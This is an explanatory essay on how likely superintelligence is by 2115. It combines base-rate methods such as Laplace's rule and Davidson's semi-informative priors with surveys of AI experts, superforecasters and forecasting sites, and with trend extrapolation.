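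Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a charitable reading on which "great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%. But they would have bet at odds as good as five to one on a second list of "less likely" innovations. Those odds imply a probability of up to 83%, and the items on the first list must have seemed likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, worse than untrained people answering quiz questions. He also warns that nobody asked other experts about the same hundred items in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the list was.

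Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He attributes the difference to decades of steadily rising capabilities and falling costs in computing, trends that a forecaster could extend.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast reached made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. A fuller report on this research, written for the US Department of Defense in 2012, supports forecasting from trends. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), methods that extend a measured trend predicted timing better than methods that collect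 opinions.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take as to underestimate it. This is a good reason not to automatically add a few decades to any date an expert gives, even though Simon's forecast and those for fusion were too early. Adding decades would have made Wilbur Wright's forecast worse, because he had already overestimated how long flight would take.

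Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, and the researchers couldn't explain why from their data. This doesn't support forecasts of superintelligence, because the successful computing forecasts mostly predicted that machines would get faster, cheaper and better connected. Simon and Good also made forecasts about computers, but they had no measured trend toward human-level AI to extend, because nobody knew how to measure how far away it was.

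### Beyond thirty years

Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, which is near the longest range anyone has scored systematically. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for studies that evaluate large collections of forecasts over ten years or more. The search turned up only a few, and none was conclusive. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and many were too vague to grade. One prediction from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

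The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political experts, who made forecasts up to 25 years ahead. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. People often cite him for the claim that experts do no better than chance when forecasting more than five years ahead. Open Philanthropy found that the measured decline in accuracy was smaller than this claim suggests.

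The year 2115 is 89 years away. To measure how accurate forecasts are over that span, researchers would need a large set of precise predictions made in 1937 or earlier, with probabilities attached. Nobody seems to have one, so any claim about the accuracy of such forecasts is an extrapolation from shorter ones.

The shorter ones support distrusting flat denials and exact dates equally. A "never" deserves a lot of weight when it rests on something like the proofs about squaring the circle or the laws of thermodynamics, and much less when it rests only on an expert's reputation. A forecaster who is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2031 is making Simon's mistake, and one who is sure that it won't arrive before 2090 could be making Wilbur Wright's.

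A missed date also matters less when the deadline is far away. Simon's prediction could come true 130 years late and still meet a 2115 deadline. But a technology can be late without getting any closer. In 1964 the median member of Gordon and Helmer's science panel expected control of gravity by 2100, and physicists today have no better idea of how to do it than they had then.

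## What probability do base rates give before looking at AI itself?

For something that has never happened, we need a base rate that starts above zero and falls as the failures add up. AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and nobody has built human-level AI in the 70 years since. If we used the success rate so far as the base rate, the probability would be zero for 2115 and every later date. The same method would have given a probability of zero for the airplane in 1902, a year before the first one flew.

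### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found one in the 18th century, when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is how often it has risen before. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, but nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each year without the event makes the high values harder to believe. After *n* years without it, the average of *p*, and so the chance for the next year, is

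1 / (*n* + 2)

The rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one without, and then taking the share of years with a success. After 70 years without success, the chance of human-level AI in 2027 is 1 in 72, and the chance by the end of 2115 is about 56%.

That is too high, as *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, points out that the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone using it in 1956 would have given human-level AI a 91% chance within ten years. Under the rule, past failures are the only reason for doubt, although we already know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will probably stand for about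 another month, when we already know that most buildings last far longer.

The choice of time unit also affects the early predictions. With one trial every two years, the chance of success within the first ten years is 83%, and with one trial a month it is 99%. The choice hardly matters now, because counting in months raises the figure for 2115 by less than half a percentage point.

### Starting from comparable projects

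Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first year with 1/*N*, choosing *N* by looking at comparable projects. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). This gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. With *N* = 300, for example, someone in 1956 would have given even odds of success within 299 years.

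He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. It is what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much AI research is going on and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, without costing more than a human.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*:

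| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
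| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he finds most informative, he listed 11 achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so his cautious estimate assumes a 25% chance of success in 100 years. He uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 mainly as a check, because if every ambitious project had a high yearly chance of success, the world would get several revolutionary inventions per decade, and it doesn't. The best data are for mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

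Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

His final estimates combine several ways of counting trials and include an initial 10% or 20% chance that AGI is impossible. As of the end of 2020, they were:

| | Low | Central | High |
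|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

### The sum for 2115

The simplest version of Davidson's method, which counts calendar years, is easy to extend to 2115. If we treat 2026 as over, there have been 70 failed years, from 1957 to 2026, and 89 are still to come. The chance of failure in 2027 is (*N* + 69)/(*N* + 70), in 2028 it is (*N* + 70)/(*N* + 71), and so on. When we multiply all 89 fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*N* + 69)/(*N* + 158). The chance of arrival is the rest:

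P(by 2115) = 89 / (*N* − 1 + 70 + 89)

| First-year chance in 1957 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2115 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 56% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 34% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 19% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 8% |

A constant 1% chance each year would give a 59% probability by 2115. Here, a first-year chance of 1% gives only 34%, because each year without success lowers the estimate for the next.

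These figures are for human-level AI, and they don't depend on anything known about AI's progress. The method would give the same answer if the best AI in 2026 could barely play checkers. In Davidson's calculation, the absence of AGI by the end of 2025 is enough to lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years are left, even though few people who watched AI from 2021 to 2025 became more skeptical.

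The probability for superintelligence must be the same as for AGI or lower, and Davidson notes that his most informative reference class fits superintelligence less well. His definition of AGI is also stricter than the 2015 question because it limits running costs, while a superintelligence that cost a million dollars an hour to run would still count as existing.

The 70 failures have a modest effect on the yearly chance. With *N* = 300, they lower it from 1/300 to 1/370, and with *N* = 1,000, they hardly change it. The failures so far therefore can't justify a very low estimate. Anyone who gives one must have thought from the start that the task would take many centuries or was probably impossible.

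The commenter's estimate of one in a million by 2115, or about one in 100 million a year, is extreme. Davidson's formula gives that estimate only if *N* is about 89 million. A person with that view in 1956 would have thought AI research had an even chance of needing at least another 89 million years.

Other choices matter much less than *N*. With *N* = 300, the chance by 2115 is 19%. Starting the count in 2000, when a very large project could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises it to about 21%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to about 15% if earlier years count in proportion to their technological progress. Giving each failure twice as much weight lowers it to about 16%.

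The assumption that every year starts with the same unknown chance is false, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957. A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's explanation of the framework, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" and called the method useless. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over possible waiting times. He also tried a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, AGI became less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones, and the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. That is a decent defense, but his model doesn't account for how many of the achievements are still missing. Someone who was sure that three hard and unrelated ones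 remained would get a much lower number for the next decade.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI will take, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years seems about as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

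He assumes that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year and AI by about 11%, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

For 2115 it makes less difference, because faster growth also means more failed trials in the past. If AI research grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% after that, the chance with *N* = 300 is about 21%, compared with 19% for calendar years. Growth of 11% until 2115 would give about 32%, but would also mean hundreds of millions of AI researchers, which is hard to imagine unless AI systems count as researchers.

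Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train one AI system. This gives his highest central estimate for 2036, 15%, because computing gets cheaper quickly and companies have been spending more on it. The estimate depends on future spending and on guesses about how much computing power is worth compared with research. In his conservative scenario, the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036, a level the industry has long since passed.

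Neither input can keep growing at these rates forever, and trials become rare once growth stops. In one of Davidson's examples, research grows at the typical rate until 2100 and then levels off. The chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is then 41%, compared with well under 1% if each calendar year counts as a trial. "Not by 2115" is therefore more plausible if progress depends on ever more researchers and computers and their growth ends soon.

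### Choosing the reference class

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for a much broader reference class than Davidson's. Since there is little evidence that anyone can predict the distant future well, he would start a forecast for the next hundred years from the last hundred, with some attention to the last thousand and ten thousand, and adjust it only slightly for arguments about AI in particular. Automation has been gradual for centuries and has come mostly from specialized tools. General-purpose tools are usually worse at each job; a Swiss army knife, for example, is a poor saw. Machines can go from far below human level to far above it on one task within a few years, but moving on to the next kind of task has been slow. He therefore expected AI to advance gradually and stay narrow, though he accepted that it might not.

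This is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will suddenly break with history. It is a weaker reason to expect no superintelligence by 2115, because 89 years of gradual automation could cover nearly all intellectual work, and a group of narrow systems working together could count as superintelligence. MacAskill was also writing when AI systems were still very narrow. It's also unclear which period the base rate should come from, since a typical century of the last ten thousand years brought far less new technology than the twentieth did.

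The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, extrapolated from the field's past progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, he guessed that his area of AI had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, and that progress had not sped up. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, and he concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

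Over the next five years he asked other specialists about their own areas. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings replied that 20 years earlier, computers had already been better than people at constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that obey a set of rules.

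Hanson's question has the advantage that experts answer it from experience and don't have to predict anything. But the result depends heavily on whom one asks. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied his method to his own sample and to a larger survey of machine learning researchers from 2016, and calculated when the median subfield would reach human level:

| Who answered | Median date |
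|---|---|
| About 15 experts asked by Hanson | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their area (8 people) | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in their area (38 people) | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers (107 people) | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in their area (69 people) | 2044 |

The newer researchers may have overrated what they had seen. Or progress may have sped up, in which case the veterans' averages include many slow years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating.

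Extending the trend in a straight line has another problem. In the 20 years before Hanson's post, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If the 5% to 10% depended on that growth, another 372 years of progress at the same rate would require computing power to grow by a factor of about 10^53, which is physically impossible. That growth would also provide vastly more computation than evolution used to produce human brains, which a rough estimate cited by Davidson puts at 10^41 operations. AI might lack ideas rather than computing power, or progress might slow when the growth ends, but it seems at least as likely that the last 90% of the distance will go faster than the first 10%. For example, a dollar earning 10% interest a year takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion.

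Hanson's view has changed less than AI technology has. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was at least a century away, and wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that it "probably won't be here until 2150". He recalls that AI demonstrations impressed him so much in 1983 that he left graduate school for Silicon Valley. Similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, he writes, and people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". His 2150 date isn't very skeptical by the standards of this section. If it means a 50% chance by 2150, a curve shaped like Davidson's gives about 42% by 2115. With *N* = 300, the probability doesn't reach 50% until 2395.

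The obvious objection to base rates is that one can choose a reference class to suit any conclusion. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested comparing AI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon, or using the time from the first idea of a technology to its realization, which for flight was more than two thousand years. Those comparisons make AI seem distant, but a commenter under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gave an argument for expecting it soon. If the number of people interested in AI's arrival grows exponentially until it arrives, most of them live shortly before the event, so someone wondering about it today should expect to be near the end. This assumes that interest keeps growing until AI arrives rather than fading first.

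The complaint is partly right, but some classes are better than others. Unlike AI, immortality and teleportation have never been the central aim of a large, well-funded research field that most experts thought would eventually succeed, and this difference plausibly affects the chance of success. Using several classes also helps, as does choosing them before working out what they imply. Davidson wanted to test his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, which would be better evidence than any argument about which class is natural. His lowest and highest values for the first-year chance, 1/3,000 and 1/50, give 3% and 43% by 2115. The choice of class therefore makes a big difference, but no plausibly relevant class gives a chance close to one in a million.

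### How evidence moves a prior

Evidence about AI itself can change the 19% prior a lot. The easiest way to calculate the change is with odds. For *N* = 300, the prior is exactly 89/458, or odds of 89 to 369. We multiply these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if human-level AI is coming by 2115 than if it isn't.

If the evidence is ten times more likely if superintelligent AI is coming than if it isn't, the odds become 890 to 369, or a probability of about 71%. The same evidence would raise the 8% for *N* = 1,000 to about 45%, and Laplace's 56% to about 93%. It would raise a probability of one in a million only to about one in 100,000. Going from one in a million to 71% would take evidence more than two million times more likely if superintelligent AI is coming. Someone who starts at one in a million will therefore probably stay a skeptic until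 it exists.

How impressive a result looks is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio. Hanson's remark about demonstrations implies that their ratio is close to 1, because impressive ones would appear every decade whether or not human-level AI was near. The ratio also compares arrival by 2115 with all other futures, including ones where AI arrives in 2130. The year 2026 might look much the same in those futures, so even spectacular progress can be weaker evidence that AI will arrive by 2115 than that human-level AI is possible.

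It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI system proves two famous theorems, and each proof is ten times more likely if human-level AI is coming. The combined likelihood ratio isn't necessarily 100, because a system that can prove one theorem is more likely to prove the other. Similarly, someone who has already raised the prior because of growth in computing power shouldn't raise it again for the same reason. Most of the disagreement about 2115 is probably about the size of these ratios, since raising the first-year chance from 1/300 to 1/100 only about doubles the odds.

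## What do experts and forecasters expect?

Most people who follow AI closely expect human-level AI before 2100. The probabilities they give already combine some kind of prior with the AI progress they have seen, though few of them use explicit odds to do this. Nobody has run a major survey on whether superintelligence will exist by 2115. Etzioni's 2016 poll covered superintelligence but grouped all dates after 2041 together. Anyone who wants the experts' probability for 2115 has to estimate it from their answers to other questions.

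### The expert panel of 2026

The closest current evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, sent out in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

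AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, and the system can't cost more than five times as much as the human labor. That's a demanding version of human-level AI, since nine in ten professionals would fail it in their own occupation. It is still far below superintelligence, because an AI could meet it and be worse than the top few percent of people in every field. (A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which would be a much higher bar.)

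Strictly speaking, the 80% is the probability that a future panel will vote that AGI exists. The institute words some questions this way so that it can reward accurate answers even when there is no objective test. Someone who was sure that AGI is coming, but expected experts to keep arguing about it, should have answered less than 80%. Few of today's panelists will still be voting in the 2090s, so they also had to predict how their successors would vote. But over 74 years, a delay of a few years between AGI's arrival and its recognition makes little difference.

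In a similar question in the panel's first survey, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later pick each as the best match for what happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share they expect is 24% and the most likely share is 10%, but neither is the 20% chance they give rapid progress.

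The institute corrected the wording of its report within weeks, but some panelists may have read the question the way the institute first described it, and their answers couldn't be corrected. The 2026 question avoids this particular problem because it asks for the probability that the share will pass 50%.

### From 2100 to 2115

"Before 2100" stops 16 years short of the deadline. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by the end of 2099. The chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, not in 2050, the year people are likely to quote. Between 2065 and the end of the century, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls from 40% to 20%, a hazard rate of about 2% a year. If that rate continues for 16 more years, the remaining 20% shrinks to between 14% and 15%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2115 is about 85%.

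The hazard might well be lower by then, since the panel's figures imply about 2.7% a year in the 2050s. At 1% a year, the probability by 2115 would be 83%, and if the hazard were zero after 2099, it would stay at 80%. The extension past 2099 is a guess, but it has little effect on the result.

Multiplying the medians is a bigger weakness. The median probability and the median dates can come from different people, so the product may not match anyone's opinion. Imagine three panelists who give AGI a 100%, 80% and 10% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive, they give it a 90%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own probabilities for 2050 are 90%, 16% and 5%, with a median of 16%. The 80% for the century doesn't have this problem, because the panelists gave it directly.

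Moving from the 19% that base rates gave for *N* = 300 to 85% takes evidence that is over 20 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2115 than if it isn't. That update is strong but not absurd. One way to describe the median expert's view is that the last decade of AI has provided evidence that strong.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

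This is odd because a job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The gap between the two forecasts was more than sixty years in both the 2022 survey and the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment can explain the gap only if people ignored that instruction. Only the people answering about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that picturing a surgeon at work makes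 full automation feel further away than the phrase "every task" does, but Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

Both dates come from an average of respondents' forecasts, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworked the data, treating the two wordings as one question and using the median curve instead of the average. The last column below gives the result for 2115.

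| | 20% | 50% | 80% | By 2115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | Just over 80% |
| Occupations, average curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | About 50% |
| Both together, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | Over 80% |

(His recalculation puts the middle date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

One survey can therefore support either "about 50%" or "over 80%" for human-level AI by 2115. Readers mostly hear the more optimistic version. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and the other 13 gave neither.

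Researchers disagree widely about occupations, so the 50% doesn't mean that they think the odds are even. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Even with both wordings combined, a quarter of respondents gave human-level AI a chance of 25% or less by 2103, and another quarter were practically certain of it.

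Part of that spread comes from another difference in wording. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years in the first group and within 40 years in the second.

### Earlier forecasts for the century

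Before these surveys, the most cited was Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people and got 170 responses. They asked when machines would be able to do "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person does, a much lower bar than doing every task. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

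Twenty-eight people ticked "never" for the 90% date. Only two ticked it for the 10% date, so many of the 28 probably meant only that they would never be 90% sure. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes the later dates look somewhat firmer than they were. They also published a vote from a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop. It asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. The change between 2006 and 2012 is too large for any event in AI to explain. The 2006 wording invites people to think about love and consciousness, unlike the 2012 phrase "most human professions".

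Superforecasters first gave dates for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with incentives for accuracy and months of discussion in teams. The question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Bostrom was born in 1973, so for the later dates the forecasters presumably took him to stand for any careful judge. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these were the median answers:

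| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (about 30) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Superforecasters now give about an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and their median year of 2047 implies about a 40% chance by 2047. Comparison with their 2022 forecast is rough because the judge and the definition are different. But their probability for the middle of the century seems to have nearly doubled since then, while their probability for the whole century has hardly changed. If that's right, four years of surprising progress mostly made them expect arrival earlier within the century. AI news should therefore change a forecast for 2115 less than a forecast for 2035.

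In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, estimated a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that, under hostile questioning, can pass for a highly capable human who has experts to consult. Their figure for 2030 was 31 times the superforecasters', but the two groups' figures for 2100 were only six percentage points apart.

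The tournament's follow-up survey gives reason to doubt that forecasters agree about the century and disagree only about the date. Its organizers asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, which they defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound transformation of the world. The median superforecaster said 13%, whereas the tournament's own figures had reached 20.5% by 2050 and later rose to 75%. The stricter definition accounts for some of the difference. But some people evidently had no settled opinion and formed a new one for each question, since about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070.

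The tournament also included an easier milestone, an AI that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, do well on programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The median superforecaster gave it a 95% chance of existing by 2120.

Forecasters also don't respond to definitions as much as they should. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machines had to outdo the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That's considerably easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, as the 2016 and 2022 surveys required. Yet Hadshar lists the 2019 survey's 50% date as 2060, within a year of the dates from the other two.

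### Who gets asked

In February 2026, the organizers of a conference on existential risk surveyed attendees before the event. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 of them. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The attendees' median date for AGI was 2033, and the latest was 2045. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a similar group, people who chose to take part in a 2025 forecasting exercise about AI, gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. In mid-2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, had a median forecast of November 2030 for the first general AI system.

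These people have probably thought about the question more than most AI researchers have. But someone who expects AGI in 2150 is unlikely to choose a career in preventing AGI disasters, or to forecast next year's benchmarks. Commenters on the survey of safety leaders made this point, and one added that the summit had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular school of thought.

Some of these people are also less sure than the narrow range of their median dates suggests. Another commenter cited January 2026 forecasts of *superintelligence* by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who are known for expecting it soon. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Both left at least a 10% chance that superintelligence won't exist by 2115. These are the opinions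 of two people, but they are about superintelligence itself and extend past 2115, which is not true of any large survey's forecasts.

The survey of AI researchers, reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), has the opposite problem. Grace and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at the chosen venues, and although only 15% replied, they found no sign that enthusiasts were much likelier to do so. But just 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years sooner than everyone else did, and it's hard to think of a technical reason for that. The combined forecast also gave AI only a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem,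 within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

The 2026 panel is probably the best of these sources, because it is recent and the institute recruited people for their expertise or forecasting record, regardless of their views on AGI. Its agreement with the superforecasters is weaker evidence than if the two groups had worked independently, since both read the same news and each other's forecasts.

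### From AGI to superintelligence

The panel's 80% is for AGI, but journalists sometimes confuse AGI with superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the panel's earlier results as a timeline for superintelligence. A forecast of superintelligence must also account for the time between AGI and superintelligence, which three groups have estimated.

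Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely it was that, once human-level AI existed, machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. The 30-year median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 50% among the most cited AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked about AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions, and the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

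The low figure for two years is hard to reconcile with another of their results. The median respondent also thought there was about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The answers to both questions have hardly changed since 2016, which may mean that researchers hold stable views or that they haven't revisited them.

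Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much faster transition. In a 2025 snapshot of the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the median forecast was about 30 months from the first weakly general AI to superintelligence. The middle half of the forecast ranged from eight months to ten years, but there was also a 12% chance that the transition would take more than 50 years.

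The table combines these answers with the panel's dates. It uses the figures from Grace and colleagues, 10% within two years and 60% within 30. These figures imply a hazard of about 2.9% a year between years two and 30, and the table assumes the same rate afterwards.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that superintelligence follows by the end of 2115 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 91% | 18% |
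| 2040–2050 | 20% | 88% | 18% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 82% | 16% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 64% | 13% |
| 2100–2115 | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Total | 85% | | 66% |

The total is about 60% using the answers of the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. It is about 75% using either the answers of all the survey's respondents or the Metaculus forecast.

This is a chain of medians from different groups, years and definitions, and it has all the weaknesses of the three-panelist example. Grace and colleagues' respondents were also starting from a machine that already beats people at every task, including physical ones, while the panel's AGI could be incapable of physical tasks and worse than the best professionals. The step up from the panel's AGI might therefore take longer than the respondents said.

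The assumption about what happens after 30 years has a larger effect. Some of the researchers who said 60% may have expected AI to keep improving slowly, while others may have thought that if it wasn't vastly better than people within 30 years, it never would be. If the chance stays at 60% after 30 years, the total for 2115 falls from 66% to about 49%.

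## Does the progress of 2025 and 2026 point to superintelligence within years?

The experts on the 2026 panel answered in April and May. Months later, in November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Within weeks several forecasters were talking about superintelligence by 2030, and some about 2027. Most of these dates come from extending recent trends, so they depend on what the forecasters measured and on whether the trends continue.

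### How to extend a trend

A trend forecast needs a measurable quantity, its growth rate, and the level at which the milestone arrives. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated that level by comparing the computing power needed to train AI with the computation done by brains and by evolution. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

Forecasters now mostly use METR's *time horizon*. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, METR gives models many tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

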